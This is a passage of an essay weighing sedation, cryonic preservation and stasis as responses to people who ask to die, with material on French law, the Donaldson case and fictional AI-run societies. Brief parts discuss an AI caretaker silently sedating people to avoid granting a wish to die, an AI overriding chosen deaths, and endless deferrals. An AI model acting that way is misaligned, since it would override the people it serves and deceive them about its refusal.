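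That share would determine how much a caretaker could learn by waking people. Suppose half of the people who ask to die are exhausted and the other half have a settled wish. After a respite, 40% of the exhausted people and 5% of the settled ones say they want to go on living. If the caretaker offers another respite only to those who still ask to die, 61% of those still asking after one respite have a settled wish. After three, about 80% do, provided that each answer is independent of the last. But if each respite changes the minds of only 10% of the exhausted people, just 54% of those still asking after three have a settled wish, and the caretaker has learned almost nothing by waking them.

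A dying patient also loses more by sleeping than Edith would. Someone with ten days left who spends one of them unconscious has given up a tenth of her remaining life. That is a relief if the day would have been unbearable, but a serious loss if she might have spent it with her family. Edith would not age in stasis, so she would have just as much life left when she woke.

### France's right to be sedated until death

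France made continuous deep sedation a legal right ten years before it legalised assisted dying. Its 2005 Leonetti law let patients refuse treatment that amounted to "unreasonable obstinacy" but kept active euthanasia illegal, as Boursorama's *Adoption définitive du texte créant un "droit à l'aide à mourir"* recounts. Since the Claeys-Leonetti law of February 2016, patients with a serious and incurable disease can ask doctors to keep them deeply unconscious until death. They can ask if treatment does not relieve their suffering and they are expected to die in the short term, which official guidance takes to mean hours or a few days. They can also ask if they decide to stop a treatment and doing so would soon end their life and probably cause unbearable suffering. In both cases, doctors also stop all life-sustaining treatment.

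In 2023, a National Assembly mission evaluating the 2016 law concluded that the law met the needs of most dying patients but failed to meet the needs of some, especially those whose death was not expected in the short term. The mission lacked reliable national figures on how often doctors had used the sedation, so it is hard to tell whether patients rarely wanted it, rarely qualified for it or could not find a doctor to provide it.

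The assisted-dying law covers some of the people the 2016 law left out. The Senate rejected the bill three times before the National Assembly adopted it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld it in August with some reservations, as RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) reported, and President Macron signed it four days later. Nobody can use it until the government issues decrees setting out the procedure. In November the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, said this would happen in January 2027, according to Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*.

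The table compares the right to sedation with the conditions for assisted dying given in Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026).

| | Sedation until death (2016) | Assisted dying (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How close to death | Death expected in the short term | Advanced or terminal phase, with no fixed period |
| Suffering | Treatment does not relieve it, or stopping a treatment would probably cause it | Treatment does not relieve it, or it is unbearable to someone who has refused or stopped treatment |
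| Who acts | The medical team | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if the patient is physically unable |
| The last hours or days | Unconscious | Awake until the final act |

France's 2026 law excludes people whose suffering is only psychological, so a patient whose distress is purely existential could not obtain an assisted death there but may be offered a respite under the EAPC's framework.

*Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (Robillard, 2026) describes a draft decree that would require the assessing doctor to contact a specialist team if the patient wants palliative care. If the patient cannot get that care, the assisted dying procedure would end. The rule would prevent assisted deaths that happen because the patient couldn't get the care they preferred. But it would also leave these patients with neither the care nor the death, and without relief from their suffering.

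### Alternative or evasion

Supporters of continuous sedation usually distinguish it from euthanasia by the doctor's intention. The EAPC's revised framework gives the aim of sedation as relieving suffering, not shortening life. One test of the doctor's intention is what would count as failure. A doctor who sedates for relief has succeeded once the suffering stops, even if the patient lives for another week, but a doctor who performs euthanasia has failed if the patient is still alive the next day.

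The depth of the sedation gives outsiders some evidence of that intention. A doctor who wants only to relieve suffering will use no more sedation than the suffering requires, and Surges and colleagues do not count deep sedation for moderate symptoms as palliative sedation. They also treat artificial hydration as a separate decision, so sedation alone does not commit the doctor to withholding fluids, which might hasten death. The French right is harder to defend in this way because it combines deep sedation with an end to life-sustaining treatment, and the 2016 law counts artificial feeding and hydration as treatments that doctors may stop.

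In *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010) objected that the EAPC had not shown why the difference between palliative sedation and "slow euthanasia" mattered, partly because it had overlooked an ambiguity in "intention". The word can mean only what a doctor is trying to achieve, or it can include everything the doctor knowingly brings about. A doctor who sedates a patient and stops hydration, knowing that the patient will die sooner, intends the death only in the wider sense.

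Even if the narrow sense is the right one, it settles only whether the doctor killed the patient, not whether the patient got what she asked for. If she asked to die because she could not bear her suffering, sedation gave her the relief she wanted, whatever her doctor intended. Sedation is a real alternative for her, and it may be the better one if she or her family believes that killing is always wrong.

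Critics reply that she has also lost what matters most about being alive. If she values her conscious life, she loses it when the sedation begins, and dying a few days later deprives her of no further experience. A law that allows sedation but forbids ending her life then seems to protect her body more than her. The revised framework itself advises doctors to consider sedation carefully because the patient will probably lose the ability to interact, and to give relatives a chance to say goodbye.

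If doctors discover that they misjudged a sedated patient's illness, they can still let her wake, which they cannot do after euthanasia. But somebody has to be looking for mistakes. If the team has decided never to interrupt the sedation and has stopped the treatment that kept her alive, the chance to correct an error is small and soon disappears.

The argument from lost consciousness also explains why a person might refuse sedation and still want to die. Suppose a woman with progressive paralysis wants to die at home on an evening she has chosen, while talking to her sons. Sedation would relieve all her suffering, but she would be unable to talk to her sons, who might spend days at her bedside waiting for her to die. If her doctors offer only sedation, they are treating her symptoms when she asked to choose how her life ends.

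Defenders of sedation can accept this and still deny that she has a right to more. A health service may owe people relief from suffering without owing them a particular kind of death. That is a reason to refuse her, though, and her doctors should tell her that they are refusing. The 2026 French law comes much closer to what she wants. It allows the person to die at home with people they choose around them, according to SeniorActu's *Selon la loi, l'aide à mourir compte comme une fin de vie* (2026). Once the law applies, some patients will qualify for both sedation and an assisted death, and their choices will be better evidence of whether one can replace the other.

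### Borrowing from the hospital

A caretaker could apply most of the rules of respite sedation to stasis. The person would consent beforehand, agree when to wake and know that the caretaker would ask again. This suits someone in distress better than it suits Edith, who is not exhausted and would learn nothing from a rest. A man in her world who asks to die a month after losing his wife may be too exhausted to judge what his life could become, and a short stasis could give him a rest. But grief may ease only as he lives through it, so the caretaker should wake him often and help him while he is awake.

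Continuous sedation is harder to adapt because it depends on a disease. The doctors keep the patient unconscious and the illness determines when she dies, so they can say they did not kill her. Edith has no illness, so if the caretaker puts her to sleep "until death", it must either cause her death itself or leave her asleep for ever, and it cannot attribute either outcome to nature.

The hospital cases also suggest that caretakers should watch for a wish to relieve their own distress. In *Continuous palliative sedation until death*, a study based on clinicians' own accounts, sedation was justified partly by the distress of relatives and staff who witnessed a patient's suffering, as well as by the patient's own distress. Surges (2022), in *Review of European guidelines on palliative sedation*, lists a risk of confusing deep, continuous sedation with "hidden euthanasia". A caretaker that finds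 it painful to let people die faces the opposite risk. It may put a person to sleep as a way of refusing the request to die without saying so, since a sleeping person can't repeat the request.

Finally, doctors following the EAPC framework must get a capable patient's informed consent before sedating them, except in an unforeseen emergency. A caretaker that put Edith into stasis only because she had asked to die would be doing something those doctors are not allowed to do. If she wanted to die awake, the caretaker could respect that wish only in part, by giving her the evening she wanted with the people she chose and beginning the stasis afterwards. Everyone there would know that it could still wake her.

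## Thomas Donaldson and preservation before death

In 1990 Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician and software scientist, asked a California court to let him enter something like stasis. Doctors had diagnosed him with an inoperable brain tumour two years earlier. It had caused weakness, seizures and trouble speaking, and his doctors expected it to leave him in a vegetative state and then kill him by August 1993. Donaldson was active in cryonics and had already arranged to be preserved after death. But by then the tumour might have destroyed much of what he hoped to keep, so he wanted the process to begin while he was alive.

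Donaldson asked the court to declare that he had a constitutional right to preservation before death and to other people's help with it. Failing that, he claimed a right to help in ending his life, so that preservation could follow at once. He also asked the court to protect Carlos Mondragon, who had agreed to help him, from prosecution. Because an autopsy could ruin any chance of revival, Donaldson wanted the court to keep the coroner from examining his body. His lawyers, Ashwoth and Epstein, argued in *The Donaldson Case* that preservation would be fruitless if he had to wait for a "natural" death. Reason's *Cold Comfort* reported that the trial judge refused that September because granting the request would take "a giant step" from existing case law.

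### Why the appeal court refused

Californians already had the right to refuse treatment that kept them alive, even if they might live for many years with it. Donaldson argued that the law relied on a fiction. A doctor who disconnects life support causes the patient's death, so in his view the courts already allowed doctors to help people die. Gilbert (1992), writing for a unanimous three-judge panel in *Donaldson v. Lungren*, rejected the comparison. He described life support as a detour that postpones death, and said that stopping it lets that death occur. Donaldson had no such treatment to stop, so "a third person will simply kill Donaldson".

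Gilbert acknowledged that suicide was not a crime, and he found it persuasive that Donaldson's interest in ending his own life was more compelling than the state's abstract interest in preserving life in general. He objected to the involvement of a helper, because courts can seldom establish why someone wants to help another person die, or whether they have put pressure on that person. Donaldson compared himself to a disabled voter who needs help to reach the polling station. Gilbert replied that the state wants its citizens to vote, but wants nobody to influence them to kill themselves. He admitted that a court could conceivably design a procedure to supervise such a death, but he left the matter to the legislature.

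His worry about helpers also applies to a caretaker. The same caretaker might suggest stasis, carry it out and judge whether the person agreed freely, and perhaps nobody else could check its judgment.

The court did not have to decide whether cryonics could work, because Donaldson's own complaint stated that preservation would irreversibly end his circulation and brain function, which would make him legally dead. The loss would be irreversible in Bernat's sense, but Donaldson hoped future technology could reverse it.

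In a law review note titled *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp*, the case's other name, Pommer (1993) thought the balancing test from earlier right-to-die cases could permit preservation before death in some circumstances, but that legislation would be more effective. He also described another California case, *Mitchell v. Roe*, in which state health officials asked whether preserved people should count as dead or as "suspended", a new category. The judges left the question to future officials, who they were confident would be "far wiser than we".

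Donaldson's tumour went into remission. He died in 2006, about 13 years later than his doctors had predicted, and his body is stored at Alcor, a cryonics organisation, according to McGill University. If the court had granted his request in 1990, he would have lost about 16 years of life, and nobody would have discovered the mistake, just as nobody does when doctors give up on a coma patient too soon.

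### A death that aims at more life

Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, argue that what Donaldson wanted, which they call cryothanasia, was ethically different from euthanasia. Euthanasia ends a life to stop suffering, while cryothanasia pauses a life in the hope of resuming it when medicine can treat the disease. They think most people who ask for euthanasia would gladly avoid it if they could escape both suffering and death. Preservation would then give these people relief from suffering without the death they would rather avoid.

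If so, several familiar objections to euthanasia no longer apply. A believer who regards life as a gift from God can see preservation as an attempt to keep the gift, much like risky surgery. A doctor who has sworn never to kill would be trying to save someone from a disease that is about to kill them. Better palliative care would not meet the request, because the person is asking for more years of life.

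Minerva and Sandberg also compare the pause to a medically induced coma, and to operations in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation. Few people think these procedures are wrong in themselves. But doctors can revive these patients, and nobody can yet revive a person in cryonic storage.

They extend the argument to Alzheimer's disease. A woman in its early stages might want to die rather than lose herself gradually. Preservation could spare her both death and that decline, provided it kept her identity intact. If she woke without her memories, they think the result would still be no worse than death, since whoever woke would probably have a life worth living. It is less clear that this would benefit *her*, and they concede that in one sense the earlier person would be dead.

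One objection they consider is that preservation before death is irreversible, so the patient should wait for the disease to kill her and try cryonics then. They reply that this ignores her suffering and mental decline in the meantime. They add that nobody would have an appendix removed if irreversibility settled the question, which is similar to Sunstein's point about his wisdom tooth. Whether she should wait therefore depends on how much she gives up and how much she might gain.

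### A few months against a small chance of decades

Minerva and Sandberg treat the decision as a wager. The patient gives up her remaining years, adjusted for their quality, in exchange for a small chance of many more. They consider this rational if the probability of success is greater than the years she gives up divided by the years she might gain.

Suppose a dying woman has 0.25 good years left, and preservation now would have a 1% chance of giving her another 50. That chance is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 years on average, twice what she would give up. By this rule, preservation is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.25 / 50 = 0.5%. The 1% and the 50 years are invented, and nobody has evidence for either.

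The rule excludes most healthy people. For a 1% chance of 80 more years, a person should give up at most 0.8 years. (Minerva and Sandberg give the limit as 8 years, which would be correct for a 10% chance.) They would allow cryothanasia for a healthy 90-year-old, but generally not for someone in middle age who longs to see the future.

However, the rule compares early preservation with no preservation. The woman could instead live out her three months and be preserved afterwards, as Donaldson was. Early preservation then gains her only the difference between the two chances of success. The table holds the chance for early preservation at 1% and varies the chance if she waits.

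| Chance of revival if she waits for a natural death | Expected years gained by going early | Net result after giving up 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.4% | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 0.10 | −0.15 |

Preservation before death makes the most sense when a disease is destroying the brain, because the chance of revival after a natural death is then close to zero. A patient with a failing heart and a healthy brain may lose more than she gains from early preservation.

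Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, sets a similar limit. He thinks a request like Donaldson's is justified as a last resort, when a terminal condition is damaging the brain and waiting would make the damage irreparable. He quotes Donaldson, who saw preservation as "a draconian treatment that was my only chance to stay alive" and denied that it was suicide.

Buben is less sure about other circumstances. Future medicine might be able to stop ageing but not reverse it, which would give a healthy 43-year-old a reason to be preserved before growing older. People also die in accidents far from any preservation team, and Buben wonders whether a cautious person should be preserved before an accident happens. Neither case justifies early preservation at present. A 43-year-old who gave up 40 good years for a chance of 50 would need the procedure to work 80% of the time, and Buben himself considers success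 very unlikely.

The wager also depends on an accurate forecast of how long the patient has left. In 1990 Donaldson expected to give up a little over three years for a possible gain of 50 years, so he would have needed about a 7% chance of success. He would actually have given up 16 years, which would have required a 32% chance.

An optimist can break the rule by imagining a large enough reward, as a caretaker could with Burri's formula. Minerva and Sandberg answer that the optimist should give some weight to more sceptical estimates, and that staying alive is probably a safer way to reach the future.

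### Killing under another description

A doctor who stops a patient's heart may be killing her even if she has accepted the odds, so calculating the odds does not settle whether the doctor may carry out the wager. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, sometimes permits an act that has a bad effect as well as a good one. Andrade and Redondo apply it to what they call cryocide, a term they take from the philosopher Ole Martin Moen.

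The doctrine sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, and the person acting must intend only the good effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason to accept it.

Andrade and Redondo think cryocide meets the conditions about intention and means. The doctor is trying to save the patient, and if she never wakes, the doctor has failed. Her death would do nothing to bring about her recovery, whereas in euthanasia death is how the doctor ends the pain. But this argument depends on their view that she dies only when the information in her brain is lost. Under the legal definition that Donaldson's complaint accepted, the doctor has to cause her death to preserve her, so her death is both the bad effect and the means.

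The remaining conditions depend on the odds of success, and here Andrade and Redondo make a concession. Since there is no clear way to restore a preserved brain, they say cryocide does not yet count as morally neutral, and they advise caution until there is better evidence, such as successful animal trials. They also say the risk may be worth it for a terminally ill patient, who has little to lose. Both can be true, because what a patient may reasonably hope for is separate from what a doctor may do to her.

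That difference makes it very hard to answer the objection that, if preservation almost never works, calling it a pause does not change what happens to the patient. Suppose 100 people accept the wager in the illustration and the 1% estimate is right. One gains 50 years, and the other 99 die three months early. A doctor who treated all of them would have known roughly this outcome in advance.

Minerva and Sandberg reply that nobody knows the odds that cryonics will work, since experts disagree about it and even about who counts as an expert. They therefore call it experimental rather than futile, and compare it to the unapproved drugs that American "right to try" laws let dying patients take. Buben asks why a chance above zero should be enough to justify other last resorts but not cryonics.

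The comparison with drugs is weak. Minerva and Sandberg acknowledge that those drugs have passed a first phase of testing. A drug that fails also usually leaves the patient to die of her disease, while preservation before death ends her life. It might take centuries to find out whether preservation had failed. Requiring only a chance above zero is also too weak a standard, because it would permit any fatal procedure that nobody could prove useless.

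The objection therefore succeeds against doctors who would end a life on present evidence for the sake of preservation. It is much weaker where a patient has already chosen a legal assisted death, because preserving her afterwards does not shorten her life. But the hope of revival could lead her to choose death sooner. Minerva and Sandberg accept that this could happen, since cryothanasia may frighten people less than euthanasia and some may overestimate its chances of success. They think that losing a few months this way would not be irrational, but a patient who overestimated the odds would lose those months because of a mistake.

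### What researchers can preserve

German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) restored some function to mouse brain tissue after vitrifying it, which means cooling it into a glass-like solid without forming ice. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* reports that they vitrified the hippocampus, a region important for memory, both in slices and inside whole mouse brains. *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026), a statement from their university, FAU, says that they cooled the tissue to −130°C and that electrical signals returned after thawing.

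German and colleagues also tested long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that is thought to underlie learning. In one pathway, potentiation was about 158% in untreated slices and 138% in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.072), but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the test could easily have missed a real loss. The researchers claim only short-term recovery.

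German said in Science Focus' *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* that the study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". In an intact brain, the protective chemicals have to enter and leave through the blood vessels, and uneven rewarming could crack the tissue. Work on human cells is at a much smaller scale. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* found similar electrical activity in untreated and rewarmed organoids, small clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory.

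Other researchers aim to preserve the structure of a whole brain without keeping it able to function. Nectome, an American startup, tested its method on pigs. According to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026), the fine structure survived well if preservation began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but cells had clearly broken down when it began closer to 18 minutes. These results come from a preprint by the company's own team, so they are weaker evidence than the peer-reviewed mouse study. An independent check of such claims would need a way to assess fine structure, which Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, who are outside the company, have worked on for brain-bank samples in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*.

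Future Timeline (2026) describes these as two paths, one preserving function in small samples and the other preserving structure in a whole brain. Stasis needs both at once. Nectome's method chemically fixes the brain's proteins, so reviving someone would probably require repairing or rebuilding the brain, which again raises Williams's doubt about whether the person who wakes is the one who went to sleep. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães considers the technique closer to storing tissue for future research than to a route to immortality, according to Shafaq News' *تجربة طبية تنجح بحفظ بنية الدماغ بعد "الموت"*.

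Nectome's plans for preserving people have changed since 2018. At that time, it proposed to begin preservation while terminally ill customers were still alive, which would have killed them, and MIT ended its contract with the company, as Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome* (2018) reported. In May 2026, Hoodline reported that Nectome intended to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months and to begin preservation only after doctors had confirmed an assisted death under state law. Hoodline did not report that anyone had yet undergone the procedure.

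Harms visited the company and writes in *Nectome* that its procedure is probably much better than those of other cryonics organisations, but he warns of severe uncertainty about whether the business will succeed. He has bought two preservations from the company. He reports an early price of $20,000 after a theoretical discount of 92%, which implies a full price of $250,000.

Gilbert's main concern was that someone would have to kill a patient to preserve her. Under this plan nobody would, because preservation would begin only after a lawful death. But the plan would not have helped Donaldson in 1990, because his doctors expected him to live for three more years, far beyond Oregon's six-month limit. People with dementia have a similar problem, since most can no longer make the request by the time they have six months to live. The patients who qualify most easily still have healthy brains,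 and a planned death benefits them mainly by letting preservation start promptly.

### Waiting for safe AI

Harms works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he attributes Nectome's low early price partly to severe uncertainties in the wider world. Someone who expects very capable AI soon but doubts it will be safe may see preservation as a way to wait until an AI is both trustworthy and able to revive them.

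The prospect of such an AI gives a patient who is about to die anyway a reason to think revival slightly more likely, but it gives a healthy person no good reason to be preserved early. A healthy person could reach a future with safe AI by staying alive, and if AI turns out to be disastrous, the storage facility probably wouldn't survive either. Preservation would help them only if AI killed the living but spared the people in storage, and someone later revived them. If preservation has a 1% chance of working, it is the better way to reach the safe future only for someone whose chance of living to see it is below 1%.

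### Offering it to someone who wants no more life

Donaldson asked for preservation because he wanted to live. Edith wants to die because she considers her life complete, so the arguments in Donaldson's favour do not support a caretaker answering her request by offering her the same procedure.

Someone who wins the wager gets more years of life. Edith does not want them, so by her own account even a good chance of another 50 years is worth nothing to her. She may be mistaken, and that is the best argument for delay. But this possibility gives the caretaker a reason to doubt her request, not a reason to say that preservation grants it.

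Donaldson also consented to being woken, and waking was his whole reason for accepting preservation. Edith's request does not include that consent. Minerva and Sandberg describe cryothanasia as a radical surrender of control to future generations. Donaldson could accept that in exchange for a chance to live, but Edith would be surrendering the decision she is trying to make. Buben's reassurance that someone revived into an unsatisfactory world might still be able to choose death would help her only if that choice were guaranteed when she woke.

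The test that Andrade and Redondo use to show that cryocide is not killing gives the opposite result for Edith. Donaldson's doctors would have failed him if he never woke. If Edith never wakes, she gets roughly what she asked for, though the caretaker has failed in its aim.

Some people who ask to die are more like Donaldson than like Edith. A patient in severe pain may want to live if someone could cure her, and a caretaker could ask whether she would want to wake up healthy. If she says yes and understands the risks, stasis offers her something she wants, and she can consent to it as Donaldson did.

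Better technology would remove the main objection to Donaldson's request, that preserving him would amount to killing him, because the procedure would nearly always work. But it would make the same offer worse for Edith. Preservation with a 1% chance of success would be very close to the death she wants, whereas a caretaker that could revive people 99% of the time, and intended to, would almost certainly bring her back to a life she had asked to leave.

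## Storage and slowed minds in imagined AI-run societies

A caretaker that can revive almost anyone needs rules for when to do it. No real society has had to write such rules, and very few people have imagined a society that did. The fullest accounts are in an essay about a series of science fiction novels, an economist's forecast about copied brains, and an early book-length paper on AI design. The most relevant passage is only part of a sentence, and none of the three works contains an argument for offering stasis to people who ask to die.

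### Storage in the Culture

*A few notes on The Culture*, by the novelist Iain M. Banks, describes a fictional civilisation of thirty trillion people who live alongside far more intelligent AIs called Minds. The Culture has no poverty and no laws, and people can switch off pain. Most of them live for 350 to 400 years, then age and die. They think death gives shape to life and that it is bad manners to pretend death is unnatural.

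People who want something else can choose biological immortality. They can also have their personality copied into an AI and die happy, feeling that they continue elsewhere, or go into Storage and choose when to wake. Banks's options include waking in more interesting times, in less interesting times, every decade, century or aeon, at exponentially increasing intervals, or only when something really different seems to be happening.

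Storage in the Culture is one alternative to an ordinary death, and the Minds do not use it to talk people out of dying. Banks writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", so someone who wants to die can refuse storage. Most of the conditions he describes for waking people from storage would suit someone who is curious about the future, and Edith is not.

Banks describes the Culture as a society that settled into a rough steady state thousands of years ago and should stay there for thousands of generations. A person who asked to wake only for something really different might sleep through that whole period. Banks does not explain who decides that the times have become interesting, or what happens if a sleeper wakes and asks to die. The Minds might be poor judges of that request, because their designers make them want to live and enjoy existing.

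### Slowing a mind instead of stopping it

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An em can run faster or slower than a human, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most ems would be copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. Hanson expects that within what they experience as a few centuries, longer-lived ems would become too inflexible to compete for work.

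Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes three possibilities for an em at that point: erasure, storage in an archive, or running very slowly on its investment income. Hanson writes of a "comfortable indefinite retirement". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this phrase on Econlib (2016) while arguing that Hanson greatly overstates how good ems' lives would be. Hanson also expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. But he is predicting what a competitive market would produce, and his retirees slow down because speed costs money, not because they have asked to die.

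An archived em is in stasis and experiences nothing, whereas a slowed em keeps having experiences while the outside world seems to speed up. Suppose the caretaker could turn Edith into an em without ending her life, which Williams's example of Charles gives some reason to doubt. If it ran her at a thousandth of human speed during a ten-year waiting period, the ten years would feel like less than four days. She could still talk to other people, but a sentence that took her ten seconds to say would take almost three hours to reach them.

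*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that an em needs about the same amount of memory at any speed, so below a certain speed, slowing it further saves almost nothing. The estimates of that speed range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. Grace comments that at these rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". An em that had run at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

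| State during a ten-year wait | How long the wait feels | Can she change her mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Awake at normal speed | 10 years | Yes |
| A thousandth of human speed | Less than 4 days | Yes, but she has little time to think |
| A ten-billionth of human speed | 0.03 seconds | No |
| Stasis | No time at all | No |

Moderate slowing suits someone who is waiting for news from the outside world. A patient who hoped for a cure within ten years would experience less than four days of pain in that time, and she could ask to stop at any point. Slowing would do little for the grieving widower, who may need to live through those years to feel any better.

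A slowed mind also experiences less time before something outside it goes wrong. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, partly because they respond slowly and faster ems can usually ignore them. They are also subjectively closer to death, because em civilisation may be unstable and they would experience less time before it collapsed. He suggests in his book that the whole em era might last only a year or two. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience about 9 to 18 hours of it.

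Saved copies make it harder for an em to be sure of dying. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes. If Edith were an em and the caretaker erased only the running version, anyone with a saved copy could restart her. A copy from five minutes earlier would still want to die, but one from fifty years earlier might not. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember something, rather than as death. A caretaker that restored the earlier copy might describe Edith's lost fifty years the same way, but she would not have chosen to forget them. Her right to die would therefore have to cover her saved copies.

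### An AI that enforces consent

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a hypothetical "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would do what people ask unless doing so would violate someone else's rights. It would refuse a request to kill another person, to give anyone more than their share of resources, or to upload people into computers against their will. Someone who tried to turn their own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

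Yudkowsky's account of the Sysop does not mention a request to die, so one can only infer how the Sysop would respond. Edith's death would not violate anyone else's rights under these rules. In one of his short summaries of friendly behaviour, Yudkowsky calls for eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which suggests that he would treat a voluntary death differently. He also raises the case of a doctor who helps a terminally ill patient to die, at the patient's informed request, as a possible exception to the rule that a friendly AI does not kill.

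The Sysop would therefore probably grant Edith's request after checking that she understood it and that nobody was pressuring her. It could offer her stasis, but a compulsory ten-year wait would be hard to square with the goal of eliminating coercion. A short delay would be easier to justify if she had a fact wrong, because the summary also lists involuntary stupidity, but telling her the fact would usually be enough. Yudkowsky says he has never heard a good argument that death is a good thing, but he wants the AI to be able to discover that he is wrong, or that such decisions belong to each individual.

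When the Sysop takes over in the scenario, it lets everyone choose between uploading and staying on Earth, and they may stay temporarily while they decide. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky considers whether an AI should pause its own self-improvement so that its programmers can catch up. He thinks a temporary delay can be justified, but probably not a series of delays that is only an excuse for loss of nerve. The same objection would apply to a caretaker that renewed Edith's wait every year.

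Discussion on internet forums is no more developed. Some posters have worried that an AI might treat a finite lifespan as a form of suicide and keep everyone alive. Others have replied that human rules against suicide often make exceptions for a stable wish to die. They are debating whether an AI should refuse a request to die, and detailed proposals for long delays or pauses in place of deletion are hard to find.

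### What the waking terms must settle

An AI that enforces consent can act only on what a sleeper agreed to before she lost consciousness, so she must set the conditions for waking her in advance. Most of the options come from Banks's list, and the table adds waking at another person's request and never waking.

| When to wake her | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Nobody has to judge anything | Good news may come long before or after it |
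| When a particular event happens | She wakes for a reason she chose | Somebody must judge whether it has happened |
| At growing intervals | She can revise the terms each time | She may wake many times for nothing |
| When another person asks | Someone who knows her can decide | That person may act for their own sake |
| Never | She gets what is closest to her request | Somebody could still change the rule |

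An event works well as the condition for waking a patient who is waiting for a cure, because doctors could agree on whether one exists. Edith would struggle to name an event, since she does not expect anything to change her mind. If she asked the caretaker to wake her for "something important", she would give it almost complete discretion.

Letting other people decide when someone wakes creates problems. Edith's daughter might wake her out of loneliness, and then a grandson might do the same. If only Edith's husband may wake her and only she may wake him, neither will ever wake once both are in storage. The terms therefore need a fallback in case the chosen person dies, disappears or enters storage too.

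Whoever has the power to wake Edith should not be the only judge of whether the conditions for waking her are met, especially if they want her back. The caretaker could be required to get the agreement of someone Edith chose. This would prevent some unwanted wakings, but also some wanted ones. If the caretaker and the chosen person would each recognise a good reason to wake her 90% of the time, and they judged independently, both would recognise it only 81% of the time.

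Yudkowsky proposes a simpler arrangement, in which an AI that kept improving itself without supervision would go into stasis until its programmers came to check it. Only other people could then wake it, which is reasonable because the stasis is meant to protect them, whereas Edith's is supposed to be for her own benefit.

The terms must also say what happens if they lapse or need changing while she is unconscious. Suppose she asks to wake after 100 years, and a war is going on when the date arrives. She would probably want the caretaker to wait. But an unlimited power to postpone would bring back the problem of endless deferral, so she could allow the caretaker a total of ten extra years and say whether she should wake or die after that. She could also list the only reasons for which it may wake her early.

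### Waking at doubling intervals

Suppose Edith sleeps at Banks's exponentially increasing intervals, with the first sleep lasting one year and each later sleep lasting twice as long as the one before. If the time she spends awake is negligible, she first wakes after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years, and her *n*th waking comes after 2^*n* − 1 years. The ninth comes in year 511 and the tenth in year 1,023, so she wakes about ten times in the first thousand years. Waking her once a century would also mean ten wakings, but the first would come after 100 years, whereas doubling the intervals puts six of the ten in the first 63 years.

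Each of her sleeps is a year longer than all the earlier ones combined, so each time she wakes, slightly more than half of the history since she first fell asleep is new to her.

The caretaker might also hope to learn how settled her wish is. Suppose it starts with even odds that she is a steady petitioner, with a 95% chance of repeating her request each time, or a wavering one, with a 50% chance, as in the comparison of waiting periods. The last column of the table shows how confident it would become that she is steady if she kept asking to die and each answer were independent.

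| Waking | Year | Length of the last sleep | Chance that her wish is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 year | 66% |
| 2nd | 3 | 2 years | 78% |
| 3rd | 7 | 4 years | 87% |
| 5th | 31 | 16 years | 96% |
| 7th | 127 | 64 years | 99% |
| 10th | 1,023 | 512 years | 99.8% |

Even on these assumptions, the caretaker learns most of what it can about Edith from the first few wakings. The assumptions are also too generous, because no time passes for her while she sleeps. If she stays awake for a day each time, she makes ten requests over 1,023 years but has only ten consecutive days to think. If she fell asleep in low spirits, she may well wake in them. Her answers are better evidence of whether the changed world appeals to her than of whether her wish to die would last. To learn that, the caretaker would do better to spend a year with her while she is awake.

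Over 1,023 years she experiences ten days, as much as she would as an em running at about 1/37,000 of human speed. But she lives those days at normal speed, so she can talk to the people around her.

Each waking is hard on someone who still wants to die, because she has to take in a strange world, explain herself again and perhaps say goodbye again. Suppose this takes 1 point from the value of her life, and deciding to stay would add 100. A waking is then worthwhile if the chance that she will stay is above about 1%. If the chance were 3% every time, about 26% of people would decide to stay by the tenth waking, and the other 74% would go through ten unwanted wakings. More plausibly, the chance falls with each refusal to stay. If it started at 3% and halved each time, only the first two wakings would be worthwhile.

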